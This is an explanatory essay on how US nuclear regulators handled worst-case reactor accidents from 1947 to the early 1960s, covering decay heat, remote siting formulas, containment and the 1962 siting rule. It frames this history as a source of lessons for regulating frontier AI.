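# How US nuclear regulators guarded against the worst case, and what it implies for frontier AI

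## What can go wrong in a reactor, and why regulators could not wait for accidents

Federal officials in the United States began ruling on the safety of nuclear reactors in 1947, about ten years before the first full-scale commercial plant produced electricity. They had to decide how much protection to demand against an accident that nobody had yet seen, in machines too complex to design without mistakes. Over three decades they relied first on distance from cities, then on strong containment buildings, then on layers of emergency equipment. Over a few years in the 1960s, the reactors they were asked to approve grew about fivefold. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the hardest test of their work. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises similar questions about how large a margin to keep against the worst case and how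 fast to scale up.

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) drew general lessons from this history and the histories of four other risky technologies. Its argument is hard to judge without some idea of what happens inside a reactor.

### Why the heating does not stop

A nuclear power plant boils water, and the steam drives a turbine and a generator, much as in a coal plant. In a light-water reactor, the type that US utilities adopted, ordinary water also cools the fuel. The fuel is fingertip-sized pellets of uranium dioxide, stacked in long tubes of zirconium alloy. Engineers call the tube wall the cladding. Bundles of these tubes, standing in water inside a steel vessel, make up the core.

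When a neutron strikes the right kind of uranium nucleus, the nucleus splits into two smaller atoms and releases a few more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Most of the energy comes from the two smaller atoms, called fission products, which fly apart at high speed and heat the fuel as they slow down (Touran, 2011). The fission products stay in the fuel. Many are strongly radioactive, and the danger to people is that they could escape.

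Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. But they cannot stop the radioactive decay of the fission products already there, which produces heat known as decay heat.

Take a reactor whose core produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. One second after shutdown, according to La Radioactivité's *The embers of fission*, decay heat still amounts to 7 percent of full power, which here means 210 megawatts. It then falls fast at first and more and more slowly later. A workable approximation has it falling with the fifth root of the time since shutdown:

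P(t) ≈ 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

Here P₀ is the full thermal power and t is the time in seconds. The formula gives about 36 megawatts after two hours (7,200 seconds) and about 22 after a day (86,400 seconds). It is approximate and somewhat too high at later times, but it agrees reasonably well with published figures. It gives 1.4 percent of full power after one hour, compared with 1.5 percent in La Radioactivité, and Touran puts the level below 1 percent within a day. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives higher, rounder figures of 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day, which would leave 30 megawatts after a day.

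Thirty-six megawatts is just over 1 percent of what this reactor produces when running, but it is enough to boil away more than 50 tonnes of water an hour, all of which has to be replaced.

Engineers do not know the exact size of the decay heat either. Clefs CEA's *Safety and Residual Power* (2001), from the French atomic energy commission, puts the starting value nearer 6 percent, and gives the standard uncertainty of such calculations as about 10 percent in the early period. Engineers therefore add one, two or three times that uncertainty to the calculated heat, adding more for more severe accidents. For the 210 megawatts above, adding three times the uncertainty would mean designing for about 273 megawatts. This is the simplest form of safety margin, a gap between what a system can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. Even this margin reduces a reactor's output. According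 to the same article, a 4 percent uncertainty about decay heat keeps spent fuel in the vessel for one extra day before unloading, which loses 0.3 percent of the energy from a 300-day operating cycle.

### From lost cooling to a release

Suppose a large pipe breaks, or the pumps lose power, and no fresh water reaches the core. The control rods go in and stop the chain reaction, but the water around the fuel still boils off, exposing the tops of the fuel tubes. Steam removes heat much less effectively than water, so the cladding heats up until it swells and bursts. The hot zirconium in the cladding also reacts with steam, which adds heat and produces hydrogen. The cladding is the first barrier between the fission products and the public. Once it fails, the fission products that vaporize easily, such as iodine and cesium, start to escape from the fuel.

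If cooling does not return, the fuel melts, which is called a core melt or meltdown. The second barrier is the thick steel reactor vessel and the pipes that carry water in and out of it. A broken pipe has already opened this barrier, and a large mass of molten fuel may also melt through the bottom of the vessel. The last barrier is the containment building, a strong, nearly gas-tight structure around the reactor. Steam pressure or burning hydrogen could break it, and molten fuel could erode its floor.

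The three barriers offer less protection than their number suggests, because if cooling fails, the same heat damages each of them in turn. Most of the danger therefore comes from cooling failures. According to La Radioactivité, the leading cause of serious reactor accidents is a cooling failure after an emergency shutdown, ahead of losing control of the chain reaction.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its two duties

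The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology and put a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of it. A 1954 act opened the field to private companies. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mostly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union and a wish to show that the atom had peaceful uses. Electricity shortages had little to do with it. The new act required the AEC to continue making weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power, and to protect the public from the hazards of the industry it was promoting.

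Walker and Wellock conclude that a single agency could not do all three, and that the AEC's preference for its military and promotional work gradually eroded public confidence in it on safety. Both were staff historians at the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, so the criticism comes from insiders, and the episodes they describe support it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 Congress only narrowly defeated a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants, and the impatience behind it kept the agency under pressure to show results. The same year a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes new fuel as it runs, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite the reservations of its own safety advisers.

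Those advisers came from outside the agency. The AEC set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of leading scientists in 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as its first chairman. Its successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, was made up of part-time consultants who reviewed each license application separately from the AEC's staff. They made recommendations to the commissioners, who made the final decision.

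Promotion does not fully explain the AEC's approach, because the AEC and the industry both understood that one bad accident could destroy the business or set it back many years. In the mid-1950s they had too little operating experience to know with confidence how radiation changes a reactor's materials, how long steel lasts under stress inside one, or how to limit exposure after a large accident. Designs differed too much for universal standards, so the AEC judged applications case by case. It licensed plants in two steps. A company got a construction permit once its application gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and an operating license once the AEC found that the finished plant met its requirements. In between, the staff could work on open safety questions and order changes. According to Walker and Wellock, officials recognized that allowing construction before answering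 those questions was open to dispute, but saw no alternative given the state of the technology and the commitment to move fast. The advisory committee's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

The AEC remained the main federal body for civilian nuclear safety until 1975 (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, then took over the AEC's regulatory work but not its role in promoting nuclear power.

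### Why ordinary trial and error would not do

Scholars of decision making mostly agree that people handle complex problems by trying something, watching what goes wrong and correcting it. Planning helps, but there is usually too much uncertainty at the start to avoid mistakes. According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well only if the effects of mistakes are mild enough to bear and people get understandable feedback about them fairly quickly.

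Pesticides come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Beekeepers noticed dead bees soon after farmers began spraying inorganic poisons in the 1870s. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists complied. Other lessons took far longer and came only after a good deal of damage. Persuasive evidence against DDT, for example, took about twenty-five years. But each error hurt a limited number of people, animals or crops, and farmers and regulators could use what they learned from it to make the next one smaller.

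Reactors failed the first condition because they do not produce such a sequence of small harms. A single accident could release a large part of the radioactive material in the core. According to Morone and Woodhouse, neither side of the nuclear debate denied that the result could be disastrous. The two sides disagreed about how likely and how large such an accident would be.

It is less clear whether reactors gave prompt feedback about errors. Operators learn of minor faults, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, within minutes, but they can run reactors for years without learning how likely a large accident is. Suppose the true chance of a core melt were one in a thousand per reactor per year, and ten reactors ran for ten years. The chance of seeing no melt would be about 90 percent. A regulator looking back over a decade without a melt would have learned almost nothing about whether the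 true figure was one in a thousand or one in a million. Morone and Woodhouse put more weight on the severity of errors than on delays in feedback, which probably understates the feedback problem for reactors.

The obvious alternatives to trial and error also had problems. One was to run the technology with no errors at all, as air traffic control very nearly does, but Morone and Woodhouse regard that as a special case in which controllers have nearly complete information and few things can go wrong. Another was to melt a large reactor on purpose in a remote place and study the result. Besides causing contamination, even several such tests would show only a few of the many courses a melting core can follow. A third was to ban the technology, which would have worked, but the 1954 act had ruled that out as policy.

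The AEC assumed that people would make mistakes in design, construction and operation, and required plants in which the expected mistakes would not lead to catastrophe. Morone and Woodhouse call such a design forgiving of errors. They argue more generally that if a problem does not suit trial and error, decision makers should change the problem until it does, by first limiting the damage an error can do and then learning from errors in the usual way.

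### Five strategies and a rule for revising them

Morone and Woodhouse drew five strategies from the cases of nuclear power, toxic chemicals, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They found no case in which regulators had fully used all five.

- Protect against the potential hazard. Regulators can step in at several points between an error and a disaster. They can prohibit the technology, limit its size, number or location, stop errors from growing into accidents, contain the effects of an accident, or soften the effects on people afterward. An outright ban is usually impractical and softening the blow is usually not enough, so most of the work falls to the measures in between.
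- Proceed cautiously. When nobody knows how likely or how bad a hazard is, plan for the worst case instead of the expected one. Caution also covers who has to prove what: a regulator can treat an activity as dangerous until its backers show that it is safe, or the reverse.
- Test the risks. Where a full trial is impossible, parts of it may not be. In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They deliberately let the water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the fear was mistaken, and went on to develop boiling water reactors as a commercial type.
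- Learn from experience. Once protections are in place, small mishaps become a source of information. Morone and Woodhouse rate this as the least developed of the five, because regulators mostly waited for errors to turn up and seldom prepared in advance to catch them.
- Set priorities. There are always more possible dangers than anyone can study. Nuclear regulators did poorly here in the authors' view, moving from issue to issue as events dictated and piling up so many requirements that the important ones became hard to tell from the rest.

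A rule for revising precautions over time ties the five together. Regulators start with conservative precautions and use testing and experience to reduce the uncertainty. They then tighten the precautions if the risk looks worse than they first feared or new risks appear, and loosen them if the risk looks milder.

Recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, is the closest thing to a full example. In the mid-1970s the National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required physical and biological containment for the others. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios in the laboratory. The results were reassuring, and the agency eventually dropped all of the bans and most of the containment rules. Nuclear regulation began with the same strategy, but its requirements grew stricter over time. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the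 difference to the hazards themselves, since gene splicing was easier to contain and test. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the difference also shows a weakness in the rule. It can loosen requirements as well as tighten them only when tests can provide reassuring results. People could always think of another sequence of failures in a large reactor, and could hardly ever prove that none remained. The rule has no stopping point for that situation, which led to the dispute over how safe is safe enough.

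Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States regulated risky technologies and found "a surprisingly intelligent process" with a better record than they had expected. They say they began with the common assumption that the country had botched the job. They concede that luck played a part and that their finding is "not a stamp of approval" for the whole system.

They set out to explain why the United States had suffered no catastrophe, but it is difficult to tell from that record how much was due to regulation and how much to luck. Either can produce a clean record for a while, as the ten-reactor calculation suggests. The regulators' decisions are better evidence, because they show what the AEC required before it knew the answers, what it did when reactors outgrew those requirements, and which protections still worked in 1979 after others had failed.

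## Keeping reactors far from people, 1947 to 1953

The simplest way to limit the harm from a reactor accident is to build the reactor where few people live. Engineers call this remote siting, and it predates the AEC. According to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), planners for the wartime atomic bomb program wanted about 200 square miles at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, largely because they assumed that a plutonium-producing reactor needed two to four miles of empty land around it. Without the reactor, they would have needed half as much land. The officer in charge hesitated to spend $4.25 million and evict 400 farm families based on that assumption, but General Leslie Groves picked the site within days of taking over the program in September 1942. DuPont, the company hired to build the reactor, then worried that an explosion would send a lethal cloud over Knoxville.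 Groves was more concerned about the region's war industries, but he agreed to find another place, and the plutonium reactors went to Hanford, an isolated site in Washington State.

### A formula for distance

Teller's Reactor Safeguards Committee made the wartime practice a rule. Teller later explained that "the trials had to be on paper" because a single error could endanger a whole city (quoted in Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to provide equipment guaranteeing that it could not happen. Its members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they could, they judged the analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

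The engineer had a point, since trials on paper catch only the accidents that somebody thinks of. Distance also gives some protection against accidents that nobody thought of. The committee wanted two zones around each reactor. The AEC would control the inner zone, and nobody would live there. People could live in the outer zone (up to ten thousand, according to Morone and Woodhouse), but it could not contain a large town or an important industrial center.

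For the inner zone the committee had a rule of thumb by 1948, which engineers usually cite from a 1950 AEC report known as WASH-3:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the zone in miles, and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. The formula assumes that the reactor has no containment building and that half of its fission products escape and drift away in a cloud. It makes some allowance for weather and for the time people need to leave. A person at the edge of the zone would receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens.

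That dose is large enough to make people gravely ill and kill some. The AEC's siting regulation of 1962 used a figure about a twelfth as large. Mazuzan and Walker call the formula "extremely conservative", which seems right for the amount of material assumed to escape, but not for the dose allowed for a neighbor.

The square root makes physical sense. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor grows with its power, so if the dose falls roughly with the square of the distance, a reactor four times as powerful needs twice the distance. An early test reactor of 30,000 kilowatts would need a radius of 0.01 × √30,000, or about 1.7 miles, which is an empty area of about 9 square miles. A modern plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, or 3 million kilowatts, would need 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17.3 miles. Mazuzan and Walker similarly give 17 miles for a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity.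 The empty area would be about 940 square miles, nearly five times what the wartime planners had wanted for all of Oak Ridge.

Because the radius grows with the square root of power, the area grows in direct proportion to power. The formula requires about 200 acres per thermal megawatt, so a utility could not save land by building one large reactor instead of several small ones. A reactor of 10 thermal megawatts needs a one-mile radius. To keep the 3,000-megawatt plant within the same radius at the same dose, engineers would need some other safeguard that cut the release by a factor of 300.

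The committee had no formula for the outer zone. It found that the hazard there depended on the type of reactor as well as its power, and on local weather, terrain, water and earthquakes, so it varied with direction. The committee considered the remaining risk tolerable partly because of the distance and partly because good design and careful operation made a major accident unlikely. In its formula for the inner zone, it assumed that the accident had happened, regardless of probability.

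### The materials testing reactor leaves Chicago

The early test reactor in the example above was a real one, the materials testing reactor. It was meant to bombard samples with an intense stream of neutrons so that engineers could learn how materials would hold up in more advanced reactors. The AEC planned to build it at Argonne National Laboratory, just outside Chicago. Morone and Woodhouse date the dispute over the site to 1946–47, when the reactor was still being designed, but the committee gave its verdict on February 10, 1948, after a two-day meeting at Oak Ridge. *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee* (McLain, 1950) includes the full text of the verdict as an appendix.

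Teller and his colleagues worried that the reactor might lose its cooling water after shutdown, when decay heat could melt the fuel. The design had three independent sources of cooling water, but the committee thought an accident or sabotage might cut off all three. An hour after shutdown, the fuel would still contain about 35 million curies of radioactivity, of which about 9 million might escape as gas. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium, so the gas would be as radioactive as nine tonnes of radium.) They were not worried about a nuclear explosion, since they calculated that a runaway chain reaction in this design would release less energy than a kilogram of TNT, too little even to boil away the reactor's water.

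The committee also considered the chemical plant that would have to reprocess the used fuel. That plant might hold several million curies in solution, with perhaps ten times as much in its waste tanks. The committee said it was guessing about where the water flowed, but it thought a leak could endanger cities fifty miles or more away.

The committee accepted that careful design and operation could make dangerous contamination very unlikely, but it was not convinced that they could make it unlikely enough for this site. A release, "no matter how improbable", would be a very serious hazard to the whole Chicago area, and the prevailing winds blew from the site toward the city.

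The reactor's designers tried to answer the main objection. In June 1948 the engineer J. R. Huffman calculated that the fuel would not melt even if the pumps stopped, because the water left in the tank would circulate by itself and carry the heat away. This was plausible for such a small reactor, whose decay heat would have fallen to about 1.3 megawatts within ten seconds. The worst accident Huffman considered was a break below the core that would let the water drain out. In that case he relied on reservoirs that could supply water for about three hours, and on the fire department. Huffman and a colleague brought further calculations and some experimental results to the committee that September. The committee did not act on them, because it had already decided that the reactor would be unsafe near Chicago. That decision could still have been reasonable, since one could accept every number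 in Huffman's memo and doubt that it listed every way to lose the water.

Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, proposed a remote station where the AEC could test all of its early reactors, though he might have been expected to fight for the project. He argued that for a country with so much land and money, "a very conservative attitude on safety is not an unnecessary luxury". The committee backed his proposal enthusiastically, and in 1949 the AEC chose a desert site in Idaho.

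The search for the site was less impressive than the reasoning behind it. According to History Associates, the AEC could not tell the Army's engineers what its experimental reactors would need, so the engineers proposed sites that suited the older reactors at Hanford and sent few details about those sites. AEC officials then told a senator that the AEC would probably choose a site in another state. When it announced Idaho instead, Congress held a hearing, and the questioning revealed how haphazard the process had been.

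The site offered far more protection than the formula required. McLain reported that only a few hundred people lived within 25 miles, few enough to evacuate without much difficulty, and that nobody lived within at least 20 miles in the usual downwind direction. Contaminated groundwater would take an estimated 140 years to reach the springs that feed the Snake River.

### The Knolls reactor stays near Schenectady

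General Electric was developing a reactor of about the same power at its Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, near Schenectady, New York. Its scientists wanted to build the reactor close to the laboratory, at a site that Morone and Woodhouse place about ten miles from any heavily populated area. The committee took up the proposal in the fall of 1947, a few months before it rejected the Chicago site.

The committee disliked the location. But moving the reactor to a distant site might have kept the laboratory's staff from continuing their reactor research, and the committee thought this would be "disastrous" for American leadership in atomic energy. It concluded, "unenthusiastically" in its own word, that a place near Schenectady might be acceptable.

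The Knolls scientists responded to its concerns by proposing to enclose the whole reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. The coolant was liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water, so they designed the sphere to withstand an explosion in the core and then the sodium reactions that could follow. The AEC accepted the plan, and the reactor was built inside its sphere at West Milton, which Mazuzan and Walker describe as 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. The surrounding area was fairly thinly populated, so distance still gave some protection. But the AEC had let the designers use a strong building to make up for a less remote site, and nearly all later US power reactors followed that precedent.

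The exclusion formula cannot explain why the two cases came out differently, because it requires the same 1.7 miles for reactors of equal power. Part of the difference was that Chicago was a far larger city and lay downwind. Another part had nothing to do with safety. Argonne's director was willing to let the reactor go, while the committee thought that moving the Knolls reactor could deprive the country of a research program. The AEC's commissioners had reserved that kind of judgment for themselves and, Mazuzan and Walker note, did not intend to ask the committee how to balance safety against the needs of the wider program. The committee did so anyway at Knolls, and reluctantly consented before the sphere was proposed. The outcome was good, but it depended on the designers answering doubts that the committee had already partly set aside.

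In 1950 the AEC tried to separate technical questions from matters such as property values and population density. It created an Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems to weigh those matters against the technical findings of Teller's group. The two committees' work increasingly overlapped, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

### What distance could do, and where it failed

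The main advantage of relying on distance is that it requires little knowledge. To use the formula, the committee needed the reactor's power, a guess at the share of fission products that would escape, and some facts about weather and radiation. It did not need to know which pipe would break or what the operators would do next. It could also guess high. The committee estimated that about a quarter of the materials testing reactor's radioactivity might escape as gas, but the formula assumed half.

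Distance also protects people who never agreed to take the risk. McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1955) that reactor workers knowingly accept some danger, but neighbors have no such interest in the reactor, so protecting them is a moral obligation. In *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii* (1958), McCullough told the AEC's chairman that an exclusion distance reduces the hazard at the boundary and gives officials a chance to move people in time, though in most cases it does not provide complete safety.

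Another calculation by McCullough and colleagues shows how incomplete that safety was. It considered a reactor of 250 thermal megawatts, for which the formula gives a radius of five miles. If a year's fission products from that reactor spread evenly, they could bring a layer of air one kilometer deep and 1,000 kilometers on each side up to the highest level then considered safe to breathe. No real cloud would spread so evenly, but contamination could travel much farther than the severe doses near the reactor that the formula dealt with. McCullough and colleagues warned that even if nobody died, an accident might force the evacuation of a large city or the abandonment of a major watershed.

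Remote sites also tend to attract people. McLain expected the two towns nearest the Idaho station to grow quickly as the station brought in workers, though probably to no more than a few thousand people. The wartime program had built whole towns for its isolated plants. The AEC inherited those towns and disliked running them so much that by 1950 it wanted new production sites to have established communities nearby. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the end of the decade people were moving in around reactor sites that had once been empty.

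For commercial power, the larger problem was cost. A test reactor can sit in a desert because it produces information, but a power plant has to deliver electricity, and every extra mile from its customers adds to the cost of transmission lines. Zinn's argument about a rich country with land to spare was good for a handful of government reactors, where the government paid once and the land was cheap, but much weaker for an industry that had to compete with coal.

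By the formula, a plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts needed an exclusion circle almost 35 miles across. A hundred such plants would need about 94,000 square miles, roughly the area of Oregon and about 3 percent of the lower 48 states. The country had that much land, but utilities needed the plants near cities, where no one would clear such large circles. McCullough said in 1958 that power reactors were getting containment vessels "because adequate exclusion distances are not feasible".

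## Containment buildings and the maximum credible accident, 1954 to 1964

Utilities could calculate the cost of putting a reactor far from its customers. General Electric told the AEC in 1961 that sending electricity a hundred miles cost 0.6 to 0.8 mills (0.06 to 0.08 cents) per kilowatt-hour. That was between a quarter and a third of the cost of a large reactor's whole fuel cycle. The AEC reprinted the remark in *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), along with comments from about thirty other respondents.

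The steel sphere at Knolls had set a precedent for using containment. In February 1956 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, told Congress that "a principle of safe containment" would probably replace or supplement isolation. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether it would be wiser to keep reactors away from people. Commissioner Libby replied that no reactor was absolutely safe, but that the AEC would accept a site near a dense population if the containment building would hold back any significant amount of radioactive material. Mazuzan and Walker report that within weeks the AEC granted construction permits for three plants near large cities, all with containment. One of them, Indian Point, was 24 miles from New York City and had an unusual double containment.

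Libby had not said how much less distance a reactor needed if it had a containment building. In 1958 a rural cooperative proposed a small reactor of 58 thermal megawatts near Elk River, Minnesota. The cooperative's analysis assumed that the whole core melted and that all the radioactive iodine entered the building. Some would leak out, and a person standing in its path at the site boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid gland, where iodine collects. (The rem is a unit of dose adjusted for biological effect. For gamma rays it is about equal to the roentgen.) The AEC's staff and its safety advisers agreed that accepting such a figure might imply far too lax a standard, but they still recommended the site, with conditions on leakage and land. The commissioners asked how this compared with the standards at plants they had already approved, and the attempt to answer them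 grew into a federal siting rule.

### What the Navy did instead

Containment only limits the effects of an accident. The other half of the commercial approach, preventing the accident, came largely from submarines.

Engineers could neither isolate a submarine's reactor nor put a strong building around it. About sixty men lived beside it with nowhere to go at sea, and the major ports were mostly in large cities. So, as Morone and Woodhouse describe, the Navy's engineers concentrated on preventing accidents. They used wide margins, designing each part for the worst credible conditions rather than for likely ones, as a car maker would. Materials had to withstand temperatures and pressures well above those expected, and systems had to run for much longer than necessary. The engineers also used redundancy, meaning more than one independent way of doing the same safety job. If one system for inserting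 the control rods failed, another could do it, and the main pumps had spares. The Navy was also unusually strict about operator training, auditing and quality control. Idaho National Laboratory notes that a later submarine, the *Narwhal*, could cool its reactor without pumps except at high speed, because warm water rises by itself.

By the late 1950s the AEC required land-based reactors to have both containment and safeguards to prevent accidents. Cladding, vessels and pipes had to withstand more than designers expected them to face. Each plant needed two independent outside power lines, either of which could run it, as well as several cooling loops and backup pumps and valves. It also needed an emergency core cooling system, which would spray or pump water from a separate supply into the core if the normal coolant escaped.

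Morone and Woodhouse list mostly equipment as carrying over to commercial plants. A regulator can check spare pumps on a drawing, but training and quality control depend on what a utility does every day, and the AEC had much less control over that than the Navy had over its own crews. The Navy also relied on more than preventing accidents. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor program, testified in 1960 that a nuclear ship could enter a populated harbor only out of "actual military or national necessity". The American Public Power Association quoted him in *Comments on Site Criteria* and asked why the AEC seemed more relaxed about civilian ships.

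### The worst accident that regulators believed

To approve a containment building, the AEC had to decide how severe an accident the building must contain. By about 1960, regulators had settled on what they called the maximum credible accident, a middle course between two assumptions that seemed unrealistic. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from any city, while any site would have been acceptable if regulators assumed that designers had thought of everything and that all the safety equipment would work.

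The procedure began with a list of the ways a plant might release fission products. Regulators struck out those they judged incredible and picked the worst of the rest. The building and the site together had to keep the public's radiation exposure from that accident within set limits. In Mazuzan and Walker's account, the accident had to start from a single equipment failure or operating error, and no other credible accident could have worse consequences. Later rules use the term "design basis accident" for any accident that a plant must be designed to survive.

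For light-water reactors, the worst credible accident was a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a leak or broken pipe drains the water that cools the core. DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) explained the AEC staff's reasoning in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*. A runaway chain reaction could burst the pipes, but only if the controls and relief valves both failed and the pressure then exceeded what the pipes could bear. The staff thought a complete break of a large pipe extremely unlikely, but it could happen without any earlier failure. The water would flash to steam, and the core would melt if the emergency cooling failed or could not keep up. This accident was more severe than the single-failure definition implies, because a broken pipe alone would not melt a core whose emergency cooling worked.

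The most important accident sequence that regulators ruled out as not credible was failure of the reactor vessel. They had some reason to, since industry had used boilers and pressure vessels for more than 150 years and American engineers had kept a common code for them since 1915. But the code's section on nuclear vessels was not ready until 1963, several years after regulators began treating vessel failure as not credible.

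### From an assumed release to a distance

In 1959 the AEC first proposed siting distances, with at least a quarter mile of empty land around every reactor and 10 to 20 miles between large reactors and large cities. Industry objected strongly, and the agency withdrew the proposal. In 1960 the staff informally turned down a small reactor for Jamestown, New York. Jamestown officials complained that the requirements had changed since they began discussing the reactor with the AEC, and Congress took up the complaint. Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards staff, drafted a new version of the siting rule. The commissioners approved the final rule, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in March 1962.

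Part 100 set three distances:

- The exclusion area, which the reactor's owner controls and where normally nobody lives. A person at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine.
- The low population zone around it, where people may live if there are few enough to evacuate or shelter in time. The same limits apply at its outer edge, but for the whole time that the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
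- The population center distance, measured to the nearest edge of a town of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

TID-14844, the report by DiNunno and colleagues, shows how to calculate these distances from an accident. A reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts that has been running for a long time contains about 25 million curies of iodine-131, the isotope that contributes most to the thyroid dose. The method assumes that the accident releases into the building all of the noble gases (inert gases such as xenon), half of the halogens (the chemical family that includes iodine) and 1 percent of the solid fission products. Together these make up about 15 percent of the radioactivity in the core.

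12.5 million curies of iodine-131 enter the building. The method assumes that half of this sticks to walls and equipment, leaving about 6.3 million curies in the air. The building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, or about 8.6 percent a day at the initial rate, so most of it decays before escaping. The share of the airborne iodine that escapes is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.086), or about 1.15 percent, which is 72,000 curies.

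The amount that a person downwind breathes in is

A = R × Q ÷ (π × u × 0.014 × d^1.5)

Here R is the breathing rate (0.000232 cubic meters a second), Q is the 72,000 curies, u is the wind speed (1 meter a second) and d is the distance in meters. The term 0.014 × d^1.5 describes how far the cloud has spread in stable air, which mixes poorly. At ten miles (about 16,100 meters), the person inhales roughly 0.00019 curies. Each curie of iodine-131 inhaled gives the thyroid 1.48 million rem, so the dose is about 275 rem. Other iodine isotopes add about 25 rem, bringing the total to the limit of 300.

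The low population zone for this reactor therefore extends about ten miles. DiNunno and colleagues give 10.3 miles, with an exclusion radius of 0.67 miles and a distance of 13.7 miles to the nearest population center. The old formula, R = 0.01 × √P, would also have given ten miles for a reactor of this size, but nobody could have lived within that radius. Relying on the containment building reduced the empty area from about 314 square miles to 1.4.

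Most of the assumptions are cautious. The method assumes a constant leak rate, although the pressure driving the leak would fall, and DiNunno and colleagues estimated that this alone could make the calculated doses five to ten times too high. It also assumes that the wind blows in one direction throughout, and it leaves out the effect of sprays and filters, which might reduce the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

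The dose limits had less support. The 25 rem limit was the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, and DiNunno and colleagues warned that neither limit was an acceptable dose for the public. The thyroid limit of 300 rem had even less support. The AEC's director of biology and medicine told the safety advisers in 1961 that there was no generally accepted emergency dose for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker call the 300 rem figure "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that the evidence justified no more than 150 rem. Because the calculated dose falls with the 1.5 power of distance, halving the thyroid limit would have moved the edge of the low population zone from ten miles to about sixteen.

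DiNunno and colleagues compared the method's distances with those of fifteen reactors that companies had proposed or the AEC had authorized. Ten met both the exclusion distance and the population center distance. Indian Point was among the five that did not. Its exclusion distance was 0.3 miles, where the method gave 0.48, but the staff thought its double containment made up for the difference. The agreement for the other ten is weak evidence that the distances were safe, because the staff had designed the method to reproduce current practice. Beck defended the numbers mainly as an improvement on deciding each case by unstated standards. That seems fair, since applicants could now see which assumptions they had to satisfy or dispute.

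### "A false sense of positiveness"

The AEC's own safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had opposed putting such numbers in a regulation. In *Reactor Site Criteria* (October 1960), the committee told the AEC's chairman that numerical limits were premature. Nobody could yet prove the numbers by experiment, so they would give "a false sense of positiveness". The committee also warned that official figures might discourage research into better ones, and that a company that had met them might stop looking for unforeseen problems at its site.

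The committee already used much the same assumed release in its own reviews, but in the letter it called the reasoning "admittedly loose". It assumed such a release mainly because its members could not convince themselves that a core could never lose its coolant. They also "tacitly assumed" that the outermost barrier would hold. They expected operators to keep the pressurized parts warm enough for the metal to tear instead of shattering, so flying fragments would be unlikely to pierce the building. The committee was "more confident, but not certain" of this.

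Its members therefore wanted some protection in case the building failed, and proposed that even then nobody in a city should receive more than 200 rem. In December the committee's chairman, Leslie Silverman, sent a revised version, *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (1960). It gave 300 rem as an example, but for a much larger release containing most of the core's fission products. It also called for at least three independent physical barriers in most reactors and isolated sites for unproven designs. Silverman repeated that detailed numbers in a regulation would be "unwise" at that stage.

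The AEC's chairman, John McCone, had promised Congress criteria and was irritated by the delay. The staff and the advisers compromised by calling the document a guide. They also removed the phrase "maximum credible accident" but kept the assumed release. In one way this made the list of credible accidents matter less, because applicants now started from a largely melted core, whatever the cause. But the calculation still assumed that the containment building was intact.

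The early 1961 draft of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) *Reactor Site Criteria* kept one of the advisers' broader aims, that the number of people killed should not be catastrophic even if an accident "not normally considered credible" happened. Several companies asked the AEC to delete this. Philip Sporn of American Electric Power argued that it was unworkable because officials could not apply a further safety margin against unidentified events that the experts did not consider credible. Oak Ridge also disliked the wording, but wanted the AEC to specify which incredible accident it meant and how much radiation exposure it would accept.

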